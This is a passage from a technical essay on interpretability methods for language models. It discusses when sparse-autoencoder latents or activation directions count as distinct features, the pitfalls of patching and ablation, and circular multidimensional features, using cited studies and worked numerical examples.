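Removing *u* changes the two units by (−2, 0), and removing *v* changes them by (0, −2). The dot product of these effects is 0, so the effect similarity is 0 even though the two directions are always active together. The SAE has therefore merged two features, according to the functional criterion.

The layer can also be described as having one feature, "French", with two uses. Its direction is (0.71, 0.71), and both later units respond to it. This description fits every input the network receives, because the two entries of the activation vector are always equal. A later unit could read the first entry, the second or their average without changing the network's behavior.

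The ablations seem to support counting two features only because they create activation vectors that no input produces. On the one-feature description, (0, 2) is the vector for French at half strength, (1, 1), plus a component of (−1, 1). The ablation correctly shows how the units respond to that component, but the component is zero on every real input.

We would have good reason to count two features if the two strengths could also vary independently on real inputs. For example, a French phrase in an English newspaper might need accented letters but English quotation marks. If the activation vector on that phrase is (2, 0), the accent unit has a value of 2 and the quotation unit has a value of 0, and no single strength of "French" can account for both values.

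If the strengths of the two directions never differ on any input, one feature is enough to describe how the network behaves on its inputs, but two are needed to predict what happens when someone edits the activation vector. If the strengths differ on only one French token in 10,000, there are two features by this test, but an SAE would gain so little from a second latent that it would probably learn only one.

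### Firing and logit weights in two models

It is also hard to decide which downstream effects matter. Bricken and colleagues faced this problem when they compared latents from their two one-layer models. These models have very little between the latents and the output, so the Jacobian is nearly constant and a latent's logit weights summarise its effect. For pairs of latents that fired on the same text, they correlated the two sets of logit weights across the vocabulary and called the result logit-weight similarity.

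The Arabic-script latent 3450 and its counterpart in the other model had a firing correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of only 0.23. Both latents clearly raise the scores of Arabic tokens. The low correlation comes from the rest of the vocabulary, where the weights are small and mostly unrelated. Bricken and colleagues suspect that these small weights are interference from superposition, and would be zero if the network's feature directions didn't overlap.

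In the most extreme case, two latents from different models had a firing correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE in citations such as "@pone.0082392", and predict the full stop that follows. The full stop was the only token with a high logit weight in both models.

Suppose, for example, that the vocabulary has 1,001 tokens and both latents give the full stop a weight of 5. Every other token has a weight of 1 or −1, in equal numbers, and the two latents agree on 450 of these tokens and disagree on 550. The correlation is about (25 + 450 − 550) / (25 + 1,000), or −0.07, because the net disagreement on the 1,000 irrelevant tokens outweighs the agreement on the full stop.

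Bricken and colleagues therefore looked at the tokens that actually came next in the text. At each token *t*, they multiplied the latent's activation by its logit weight for the following token:

$$a_i(t) = f_i(x_t)\; w_i(\text{token}_{t+1}).$$

The attribution similarity of two latents is the correlation between their lists of these scores. In the made-up example, a full stop always follows "pone", so every score is 5 times the activation. The other 1,000 weights don't affect the scores, so the attribution similarity equals the firing correlation.

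This largely removed the conflict in the real data too. Attribution similarity was highly correlated with firing similarity, so latents that fired together across the two models also tended to help predict the same tokens. Bricken and colleagues concluded that firing similarity was a good enough proxy for both measures in their one-layer models.

Some of this agreement is built in, because the activation is a factor in every attribution score. Attribution also ignores how a latent changes the scores of tokens that don't come next, although lowering the score of a plausible wrong token also helps prediction. For example, the digit latent's attribution score on a single digit in base64 leaves out its low weights for further digits, which were the main reason to count it as a separate feature. Ablating each latent on every token would include these effects, but Bricken and colleagues thought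 it would take too much compute.

### Detecting a word and producing it

In a one-layer model, every latent has both an input description and an output description. For example, a base64 latent fires on base64 and makes more base64 likely. In deeper models, these two roles can separate. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured both roles in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, using 100 latents from each layer.

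They applied the model's output weights directly to a latent's decoder direction and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that are also on this list. For the output score, they amplified the latent while the model processed the phrase "In my experience," and measured how much more likely the highest-ranked token on the list became.

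Most latents scored high on one measure and near zero on the other, or low on both. Latents in the first half of the model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to have the reverse.

A latent in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82. Amplifying it moderately did not make the model write about anything primary. Amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

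A few latents score well on both measures, but even these may detect one word and produce another. One in layer 18 has "contact" at the top of its list, but steering with it made the model write "lenses". The latent probably represents "contact" as the word just read and therefore predicts what usually follows it.

These results support separating a latent that recognises a word from one that helps produce it, even if both have the same label. The timing of their firing would often separate them too, since one fires on the word and the other before it. A low output score is weaker evidence because it covers only 20 tokens, and an early latent could change the output through later layers without favouring any of those tokens.

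The distinction is useful for steering. When Arad and colleagues discarded latents with output scores below 0.1, the average steering score on an existing benchmark rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. The two- to threefold improvement they report is relative to the lower scores that the benchmark's creators had published for SAEs. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 1.07 in both layers.

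### Echo features

One concept can also have two directions because the network needs to keep track of where the concept occurred. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, consider a layer that combines information from two sources, such as the current token and the previous one. If it simply added their vectors *x* and *y*, it would lose track of which was which, because *x* + *y* equals *y* + *x*. A network can avoid this by transforming one of them first:

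$$z = x + Ay .$$

*A* is a matrix that rotates vectors into different directions. Suppose there are *m* concepts with directions *v*₁ to *v*ₘ, and that *x* and *y* are both sparse sums of these directions, with strengths *a*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ. Then

$$z = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i + \sum_{i=1}^{m} b_i\,(A v_i).$$

This is a sum over 2*m* directions. If *A* is a random rotation in a high-dimensional space, each *Av*ᵢ will be almost perpendicular to all of the original directions. An SAE trained on *z* would therefore probably learn 2*m* latents for *m* concepts, and nothing in their directions would show that *v*ᵢ and *Av*ᵢ represent the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call such duplicates echo features. A list of three vectors would produce three directions per concept.

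For toxicity, one direction, *v*, indicates that the current word is toxic, and its echo, *Av*, indicates that the previous word was. Their strengths can vary independently because a neutral word can follow a toxic one, so this pair meets the condition that the French pair failed. Whether the pair counts as two features under the functional criterion depends on how later layers use each direction.

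Suppose the toxicity of the next word is 0.9*p* + 0.1*q*, where *p* is the strength of *v* and *q* is the strength of *Av*. Both directions raise the same output, but *v* is nine times as effective. The cosine between their transformed directions is 1, because cosine ignores size. We still have to decide whether a difference in the size of their effects is enough to make them distinct features, or whether the effects must differ in kind. Wattenberg and Viégas regard them as the same underlying feature in two positions. One could also say that "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" are different properties of the text, which would make them two features even by content.

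### Why the best direction for prediction may not be the best for control

The same example shows how a direction can be good for predicting a behaviour but poor for changing it. Suppose researchers train a linear probe to predict toxic continuations from the last token of each prompt, which is always a neutral word such as "the". The strength *p* is then always zero, so the probe can learn nothing about *v* and relies entirely on *Av*, which shows whether the previous word was toxic.

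The researchers then try to make the model less toxic by subtracting the probe's direction as it generates text. Each unit they subtract lowers the toxicity of the next word by 0.1, whereas a unit of *v* would lower it by 0.9. The most effective direction combines *v* and *Av* in the ratio 9 to 1 and is about 84 degrees from the probe's direction.

Wattenberg and Viégas call this a predict/control discrepancy and cite several studies in which the best directions for prediction and steering differed. They acknowledge that their explanation is speculative. A simpler explanation is that a probe can detect something that accompanies the behaviour but doesn't influence it.

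A gap between prediction and control can arise between the encoder and decoder of a single latent, so it doesn't show that there are two features. In the terms of *Steering LLMs?* (2026), the encoder detects and the decoder generates. The "French" latent from the court-ruling example had encoder weights of (1, −0.75) and a decoder direction of (1, 0). Adding the decoder direction to an activation vector makes it more French and changes nothing else. Adding the encoder weights instead would raise "French" by 1.56 and lower "legal text" by 0.94.

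### One latent with different effects in different contexts

So far we have mostly assumed that a direction does the same thing each time. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, tested this on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using three types of SAE with about 65,000 latents each. They removed a latent from the SAE's reconstruction in up to 64 contexts where it was active and recorded each resulting change in the logits. They then checked whether the changes pointed in one consistent direction, lay within a few dimensions or were more scattered.

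They compared two groups of latents. Value-like latents carry facts and came from a task about which country a city is in. Pointer-like latents were active in at least 90% of the examples of a task that required the model to work with information in the prompt, for example by copying a word or applying a made-up rule. The table adds up the results for the three SAEs. It counts a pointer-like latent once for each task it was active in, and leaves out value-like latents with fewer than eight usable contexts.

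| Pattern of effects across contexts | Pointer-like | Value-like |
|---|---|---|
| One consistent direction | 3 | 25 |
| Mostly within a few dimensions | 3 | 2,032 |
| Diffuse | 74 | 2,589 |
| Other patterns | 0 | 26 |
| No pattern supported | 159 | 5,960 |
| Total | 239 | 10,632 |

Very few latents in either group had a consistent effect. About 19% of the value-like latents had effects that fell mostly within a few dimensions, compared with about 1% of the pointer-like ones.

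The pointer-like latents still affected the model's performance as a group. In one task, the model had to find the label that the prompt had assigned to certain words. Removing nine pointer-like latents together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples it had previously got right. Removing nine other latents with similar activity left an average accuracy of 93.6%.

We would expect a latent that helps with copying to have scattered effects. If the model is about to copy "apple", removing the latent should lower the score of "apple", and if it is about to copy "car", removing the latent should lower the score of "car". These two effects are perpendicular. If any difference in effect meant a different feature, this one latent would count as a separate feature for every word it helps to copy.

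The effect similarity *c*ᵢⱼ avoids this problem because it compares two latents on the same input before averaging. Two copying latents that both lower "apple" in the first context and "car" in the second would have a similarity of 1, even though neither has a consistent direction of effect. However, the shortcut through a constant Jacobian doesn't work here, because a single set of logit weights can't describe a latent whose effect depends on the prompt, though it may describe a latent well in a one-layer model.

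The study doesn't establish how common stable effects are in general. It covers one layer of one model, and Hoang and colleagues selected the two groups in different ways, which may account for part of the difference between them. More than half of the latents in the table fit none of the patterns they tested for. Their measure also gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so some of the scatter could come from changes to tokens the model would never have produced, as with the logit weights of the Arabic pair.

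### More than 150 latents for coffee

Researchers usually encounter latents through short, automatically written descriptions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* tests whether latents with similar descriptions behave alike. It uses the language model Llama 3.1 8B and a public set of SAEs with about 32,000 latents for each of the model's 32 layers. More than 150 of these latents have descriptions that mention coffee.

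Five of the latents are in layer 18. The researchers chose ten terms to fit each latent's description, such as "Coffeehouse playlist" for "references to cafés and coffee culture", and measured how strongly all five latents responded. The intended latent responded most strongly in only two of the five groups. The latent for "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" fired after "cup of" and "drank", including in "cup of poison", but not on the word "coffee" by itself.

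These five latents come from the same SAE, so we can compare their firing patterns directly. The overlap between most of them could mean that the SAE has split one coffee feature, or that there are several related features with imprecise descriptions. The "drinks" latent is more clearly a separate feature, because it responds to a type of phrase rather than to a subject.

Three latents in layers 6, 19 and 29 have the same description, "references to coffee", but they fire on different parts of a text about coffee and change the model's output in different ways. The difference in steering is weak evidence that they are different features. Even if the network carried a single coffee feature unchanged from layer 6 to layer 29, changing it at layer 6 would affect 23 more layers than changing it at layer 29. The researchers also found that steering in early layers tended to make the model's output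 chaotic, while steering in late layers tended to have little effect. They based these comparisons on a small number of prompts.

The latent in layer 29 provides better evidence because its firing and its effect support the same conclusion. It fires on the token "coff", which begins both "coffee" and "coffin". The researchers gave the model a sentence about a funeral that stopped just before naming what was being lowered, and the unmodified model continued with "coffin". When they strongly suppressed the latent, the model avoided that word and used alternatives such as "casket". The latent therefore seems to represent a string of letters, and suppressing it to stop the model from mentioning coffee would also make the model avoid "coffin".

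## Where does the test of downstream use fail?

The test of downstream use relies on interventions, but an intervention can create an effect that the network never produces on its own, or hide one that it does. Even when every measured effect is accurate, the directions that pass the test may not fit into a single list of features.

### A pathway that the network does not use

Activation patching runs the network on one input and replaces part of an activation vector with its value from another input. Patching along a unit direction *v* turns *x* into

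$$x_{\text{patched}} = x + (v \cdot x' - v \cdot x)\, v ,$$

where *x*′ is the activation vector from the other input. If the output changes to match the other input, researchers usually conclude that *v* carries the property in which the two inputs differ.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that this conclusion can be wrong. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number. For an input *x*, its three hidden units have the values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first unit is causally disconnected, because it varies with the input but its weight is 0. The second is dormant, because it could change the output but its value is always 0. Only the third unit carries the number to the output.

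The table shows what happens when we patch from the input 5 into the input 1.

| What we patch | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal direction in the fifth row combines the disconnected unit with the dormant one. The disconnected unit differs between the inputs, so the patch moves the activation vector along the diagonal, which switches on the dormant unit. The output is the same as if we had patched the third unit, although completely replacing the first two units has no effect.

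Ablation has the same problem. Removing the diagonal direction from (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), which gives an output of 0. Removing the third unit also gives 0. The two effects are equal for every input, so the effect similarity is 1. Under the functional criterion, the diagonal would therefore count as a second direction for the number, although the network doesn't use it.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. They used distributed alignment search (DAS) to look for a direction that represents whether this name came first or second. DAS trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the intended way. They applied it to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, and to the neurons of an MLP layer, a block that processes each token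 separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP layer matters little for the task.

| What they patched | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | −8% | 123.6% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

The percentages measure how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared. Above 100%, the model preferred the wrong name on average. The MLP layer has 3,072 neurons but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its activation space are disconnected. No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so the researchers removed only what three attention heads important to the task could not read there.

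The direction in the MLP layer depends heavily on its disconnected part, while the one in the residual stream does not. When Makelov and colleagues replaced the MLP layer's weights with random ones, they still found a direction, and its effect was even stronger. This is good evidence that such pathways can exist without the network having learned them. The researchers expect them in most MLP layers between two components that exchange a feature through the residual stream.

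They also link these directions to a method for editing facts, which can make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome by changing one layer's weights. The edit can work by switching on a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues reject the label and argue that the check for it is unreliable. In the copying network, removing the disconnected part from the third unit's direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of 5. The third unit's direction therefore keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the check, even though the network uses it.

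This result depends on the length of the vector. By the same arithmetic, the diagonal direction keeps 40% of its effect. If we first rescale the remaining vector to unit length, as the patching formula requires, both directions keep their full effect, because this small network has only one connected direction. Neither version of the check favours the direction that the network uses. The check should be more informative in GPT-2's MLP layer, which outputs 768 numbers instead of one.

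Patching whole components separates the two directions in the copying network, but only if we treat the first two units as one component and the third as another. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal direction can take over the third unit's role if we describe the hidden layer along rotated axes. They argue that the boundaries in real networks are less arbitrary, because attention heads and MLP layers tend to do different jobs.

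The first two units could also contain two features that cancel. Patching along (0.71, 0.71, 0) adds 4 to the output and patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) subtracts 4, so we could count two features instead of none. Makelov and colleagues think strong features that cancel almost exactly are unlikely to be common, and the result with random weights supports this. But a whole-component patch can't rule out cancellation in a particular case.

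Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments on factual recall, which trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. Geiger, one of the developers of DAS, co-wrote both this reply and the peer-reviewed version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). The peer-reviewed version keeps the word "illusion" but adds that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. Overfitting is less likely to explain the results on names, because the researchers tested those directions on new names and sentence templates.

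*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) shows that the problem extends beyond dormant pathways. To a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation vector add up to the effect of patching the whole vector, just as 4 and −4 add up to 0 above. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction.

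Let Δ be the difference between the two activation vectors and *w* the gradient of the output. Patching the whole vector changes the output by about *w* · Δ. The largest change that a patch along one direction can produce is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(w \cdot \Delta + \lVert w \rVert\, \lVert \Delta \rVert\big).$$

The whole vector and the best direction have equal effects only if *w* and Δ point the same way. For Δ = (1, 0) and *w* = (1, 1), the whole vector has an effect of 1 and the best direction has an effect of 1.21. For the same Δ and *w* = (0, 1), which is the dormant pathway case, the whole vector has an effect of 0 and the best direction has an effect of 0.5. A method that rewards larger effects will therefore tend to find a direction with a larger effect than the whole vector.

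Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this at the last state before the output, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as changing the entire input. On sentences from movie reviews, directions learned by DAS with a standard objective had 2.0 to 4.8 times that effect in six small models. When they changed only the objective, so that training aimed to match the whole-vector effect instead of rewarding ever larger effects, DAS came close to matching it across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates a feature better. The whole-vector patch is a useful reference for any direction found by training.

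### Compensation after an ablation

An ablation can also make a feature look less important than it is. Suppose a direction adds 4 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit subtracts three quarters of whatever the direction adds. Ablating the direction lowers the score by only 1, because the later unit no longer subtracts 3. If the later unit subtracted the full amount, the direction would look unused.

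The test can also fail when one signal backs up another. If the output is the maximum of two equal signals, ablating either one alone changes nothing, so both directions have zero effect and their effect similarity is undefined.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that ablating a whole attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate, and that late MLP layers lowered the score of the most likely token. Both effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training and so might encourage backups.

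Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measured how later units respond. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers then varied the strength of this signal, λ. At λ = 1 a neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has its value from the opposite version of the statement, and λ = 0 is halfway between. Within this range, the contribution of a later unit *r* to the right verdict was close to a straight line:

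$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

If γ is negative, the unit is a counterweight. For example, a unit with an own term of 2 and a γ of −3 contributes −1 in the normal network, 2 at λ = 0 and 5 at λ = −1. Its response to the signal is the same in all three cases, even though it seems to compensate when the signal disappears. Ahmad and colleagues argue that this explains what others have described as self-repair.

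Of the 81 later units that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. The size of the response varied greatly. As the intervention grew stronger, one unit in Qwen went from −5.7 to +8.7, compared with a total effect on the verdict of 18.8 in that model. The example from Llama went only from −0.10 to +0.25, compared with a total effect of 7.8. Rescaling by the final normalisation step, another proposed explanation, accounted for at most 4.5% of the response.

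These figures come from one task, and the researchers chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may differ for other tasks or units.

When later units compensate, the ablation result is still correct, since removing the direction really does lower the score by only 1, but it is a poor measure of whether the network uses the direction. One remedy is to hold later units at their original values during the ablation. This would reveal the full effect of 4 in the first example, but it puts the network in a state that no input produces. Another remedy is to ablate suspected backups together.

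### One latent in several roles

In small Pythia models, some SAE latents seem to encode whether a noun is singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, such as "The keys that the man holds are". The texts that activate these latents most strongly often suggest a narrower role, so a researcher who looked only at those texts would label the latents differently from one who studied how the model chooses between "is" and "are". This observation is informal, but it illustrates a problem for any test that assumes a latent has one fixed use.

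A feature that has different effects in different contexts is not necessarily several features. If a "plural" feature makes "are" more likely in one sentence and "they" in another, the network is using the same information in both cases. Similarly, the effect of the copying latents in Gemma-2-2B depended on the word to be copied.

The case for several features is stronger when the latent carries different information in different contexts. Suppose an activation of 2 means "plural" in relative clauses but "legal text" elsewhere. We could test this by patching the latent's activation from a plural noun in a relative clause onto a singular noun outside one. If the model then treats the singular noun as plural, the latent carries grammatical number in both contexts, but if it produces legal text instead, two features share a direction.

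Many cases will fall in between. A latent could encode grammatical number in every context but respond most strongly to plural nouns for groups of people. We could describe it as one number feature with uneven strength, or as a number feature combined with a "group of people" feature. To decide, we would need to know whether any later circuit responds to the difference in strength.

### Animals and attributes

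The problems so far have all concerned evidence about individual directions. Another would remain even if we knew exactly which directions every later circuit reads.

Suppose a network represents a thousand animals in a space of fifty dimensions, and each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. Each animal's direction is a combination of these attributes. One later circuit reads the "elephant" direction to retrieve facts about elephants. Another reads the "furry" direction to predict that an animal may cause problems for someone with an allergy.

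A version with two attributes shows why neither list of directions suits both circuits. Let "furry" be (1, 0) and "large" be (0, 1). Then bear is (0.71, 0.71), rabbit is (0.71, −0.71) and elephant is (−0.71, 0.71).

| Later circuit | Direction it reads | Entries needed from the animal list | Entries needed from the attribute list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about bears | (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 2 |
| Allergies | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |

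In the full example, a circuit for facts about elephants needs one entry from the animal list or fifty from the attribute list. The allergy circuit needs up to a thousand from the animal list or one from the attribute list.

Combining the lists doesn't solve this. A bear has the activation vector (0.71, 0.71), which equals "bear" at strength 1, or "furry" and "large" at 0.71 each. Adding all three gives (1.41, 1.41), which is twice the actual vector. Halving every strength fixes the sum, but then "bear" has a strength of 0.5 while the bear circuit still reads 1. The other half of the reading comes from "furry" and "large", so even this simple circuit now looks complicated.

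All 1,050 directions could count as features by the functional criterion, because each has its own use. But if a dictionary included all 1,050 at the strengths the circuits read, its entries could not add up to the activation vector.

One could argue that only the attributes are real features. The network cannot represent an elephant and a rabbit with identical attributes, so it holds no information about an elephant beyond those attributes, and "elephant" is a composed unit like "blue square". This is a strong argument about what information the layer holds, but a weaker one about use, because a later circuit reads the "elephant" direction. Describing the layer in terms of attributes would be accurate, but so would describing it in terms of individual neurons, and either description could make that circuit hard to understand.

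Another objection is that further training could produce two "elephant" directions. If the network learned a fifty-first attribute, such as the Scrabble score of an animal's name, new circuits might read an "elephant" direction that includes it while old circuits kept reading the earlier one. The two directions would have no separate elephant label in common. However, a network with a separate label for each animal could also shift those labels during training, so this problem isn't specific to the example.

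We could also change the example so that each animal has a label direction independent of its attributes. A dictionary of labels and attributes could then describe animals with unusual attributes, such as a tiny pink elephant. But a circuit that read the label together with the usual attributes would still need many entries from that dictionary.

The example is hypothetical, and it is unclear how often real networks work this way. Such a structure would be hard to detect from the directions alone. An attribute's typical weight in an animal's direction is 1/√50, or about 0.14, which is also the typical size of the cosine similarity of two random directions in fifty dimensions. An overlap that a circuit uses could therefore look like ordinary interference from superposition. This is one reason to look for features in the weights instead.

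### Which effects, on which inputs and at what strength?

Anyone who applies the functional criterion must choose which effects to compare, which inputs to compare them on, and how strongly to intervene. Suppose a network has two perpendicular directions, *u* and *v*, each with a strength of 2 in British text. In the next layer, unit P holds the strength of *u* and unit Q holds the strength of *v*. The network's score for British spelling is P + Q, and it uses American spelling if this score falls below 2.5. In sentences with a date, Q is also the score for putting the day before the month, and the network puts the month first if Q falls below 0.5.

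| Effect we compare | Sentences | Amount removed | Effect of removing *u* | Effect of removing *v* | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next layer (P, Q) | Without dates | All | (−2, 0) | (0, −2) | 2 |
| Output scores (spelling, date) | Without dates | All | (−2, 0) | (−2, 0) | 1 |
| Output scores (spelling, date) | With dates | All | (−2, 0) | (−2, −2) | 2 |
| Text produced | Without dates | Half | None | None | 0 |
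| Text produced | Without dates | All | American spelling | American spelling | 1 |
| Text produced | With dates | All | American spelling | American spelling, month first | 2 |

The count of 2 in the third row also depends on a threshold, because the effect similarity is 0.71. If only one sentence in a hundred has a date, the average similarity over the whole sample rises to 0.995. Almost any threshold would then give a count of 1, even though the effects differ clearly in the sentences with dates.

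The choice between scores and behaviour was part of the dispute over GPT-2's MLP layer. Patching the learned direction removed 46.7% of the model's preference for the right name but changed its answer in only 4.2% of cases. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as removing about 50% of the preference. Makelov and colleagues had defended this measure in their original paper because several components often contribute to the same task, and three with effects of this size could together change the answer. Scores are better for finding partial contributions, because a change in behaviour may require several contributions at once.

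Strength is harder to control than it seems, because standard ablations differ in how far they move a neuron. On the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use, setting a neuron to a value *c* gives it a strength of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-c)}{\Delta},$$

where *m* is the midpoint of its values on the two versions of a statement and Δ is the opposite version's value minus its own. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on the true version and 2 on the false one. Setting it to the average, 4, gives λ = 0 for both, and swapping in the value from the other version gives −1.

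Setting the neuron to zero gives −2 on the true statement, which goes past the value for "false" and so reverses the neuron's signal. On the false statement it gives +2, which doubles the signal for "false". If the neuron supports the right verdict on both statements, a researcher who tried this ablation only on false statements could wrongly conclude that the neuron works against the right verdict.

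## Can many directions be one feature with several dimensions?

Every candidate for a feature so far has been a single direction, but some properties seem to need more than one. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) report in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, another open language model, represent the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional slice of the activation space. The days lie in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday.

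In an idealised version, day *k* has the coordinates

$$\big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big),$$

with Monday as 0 and Sunday as 6. We could count seven features here, one for each day. We could also count two, since two coordinates fix a position on the circle, or one, "day of the week", which takes up two dimensions.

If we count the circle as two features, the choice of axes is arbitrary. We could rotate both axes by 10 degrees, and the new pair would describe the circle just as well. If we instead treat each point on the circle as a separate direction, there are infinitely many directions and none of them is privileged, as Chris Olah points out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024).

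### When a feature splits into smaller ones

Engels and colleagues define a *d*-dimensional feature as a function that assigns *d* numbers to each input on which it is active. The feature is reducible if we can rotate and shift the axes so that these numbers divide into two groups, *a* and *b*, that meet at least one of two conditions. The first is that the groups are statistically independent:

$$p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b).$$

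The second is that the distribution is a mixture of two parts that do not overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions:

$$p(a,b) = w\,p_1(a)\,\delta(b) + (1-w)\,p_2(a,b), \qquad 0<w<1.$$

Here δ(*b*) means that *b* is exactly zero, which happens on a share *w* of the inputs. This condition is meant for features that do not occur together, such as dog breeds that each have their own direction. A feature is irreducible if no rotation or shift makes it meet either condition.

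Points spread evenly around a circle meet neither condition. The coordinates are not independent, because the second must be 0 when the first is 1, but must be 1 or −1 when the first is 0. Rotating the axes doesn't make them independent, since the circle is the same after any rotation. The circle is also not a mixture, because a straight line crosses it at two points at most, and two points have zero probability in a continuous distribution. By this definition, the circle is one feature with two dimensions.

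By contrast, "blue square" reduces to two features. Let one coordinate be 1 for blue objects and the other be 1 for squares. If all nine combinations of colour and shape are equally common, each coordinate is 1 in a third of the pictures and both are 1 in a ninth. A ninth is a third of a third, so the coordinates are independent and can be treated as separate features. If blue objects were never square, the pair would still reduce to two features, because it would be a mixture.

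The definition is purely statistical, as the paper acknowledges, so whether directions count as one feature can depend on the text used. The paper suggests latitude and longitude as an example of a separable pair, but place names cluster on a few continents. Latitude therefore carries some information about longitude, and the strict test could count the two as a single feature. A definition based on interventions was also drafted but set aside because it requires a particular set of prompts.

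Strict tests are also fragile. If each day were one exact point, a line through Monday and Tuesday would contain two sevenths of the distribution, and by the letter of the second condition the days would be a mixture. A little noise around each point would reverse that verdict. Engels and colleagues therefore measure reducibility by degree, with two indices:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

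The separability index *S* is the mutual information between the two groups (how much one reveals about the other) at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index *M* is the largest share of points that fit inside one narrow band. An irreducible feature should have a high *S* and a low *M*. For the weekdays in GPT-2, *S* is 0.95 bits and *M* is 0.475 at ε = 0.1, so almost half of the points fit in one narrow band. That share is low compared with other groups of latents but far from zero.

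### Finding circles among SAE latents

An SAE could reconstruct a circle with two latents and an offset, but both latents would have to fire on every point. The sparsity penalty favours more latents spread around the circle, with only a few active at a time. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions, so a cluster of similar latents may indicate a multidimensional feature.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 GPT-2 latents into 1,000 clusters by the similarity of their decoder directions. They then rebuilt the activation vectors using only the latents in one cluster at a time and looked for shapes. They found circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century. The clusters that produced these circles ranked 9th, 28th and 15th among all the clusters on a combination of the two indices.

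For an SAE with 65,536 latents on Mistral 7B, they linked each latent to its two nearest neighbours, dropped links with a cosine similarity below 0.5 and treated each connected group as a cluster. They inspected about 2,000 of the roughly 2,700 clusters. They found the days and months again, but no other feature that was obviously interpretable and irreducible. They do not know whether such features are rare, have too many dimensions to recognise by eye, or are missed by this kind of clustering.

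### Moving a day around the circle

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of the 49 weekday prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. GPT-2 got only 8 right, so having the circle does not mean a model can calculate with it.

The researchers trained a probe to find the circle within the five dimensions that varied most. They then moved the activation vector's position on the circle to a different day and set the rest of the vector to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole vector.

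The plane they had found by clustering latents worked nearly as well as the trained probe. In layer 8 of Mistral 7B, the new answer scored an average of 2.01 higher than the old one with the plane, compared with 2.58 higher with the probe. The plane also transferred better to other layers. When they applied both to layer 6, the new answer scored 2.32 higher than the old one with the plane, while the two answers scored about the same with the probe trained on layer 8.

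This is good evidence that later layers use the plane, but it doesn't favour one circular feature over seven separate ones, because switching one feature off and another on would also move the vector from Monday to Tuesday. The researchers tried other angles and distances from the centre, and the angle seemed to determine the model's answer. But the task has only seven possible answers, so even a continuous feature would appear to have only seven values.

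### A circle tiled by *n* latents

Suppose that activation vectors lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and that an SAE has *n* latents whose decoder directions are evenly spaced around it. If only the best-matching latent may fire, it rebuilds a vector at angle φ from its direction with a squared error of sin²φ. The angle is at most π/*n*, so the average error is

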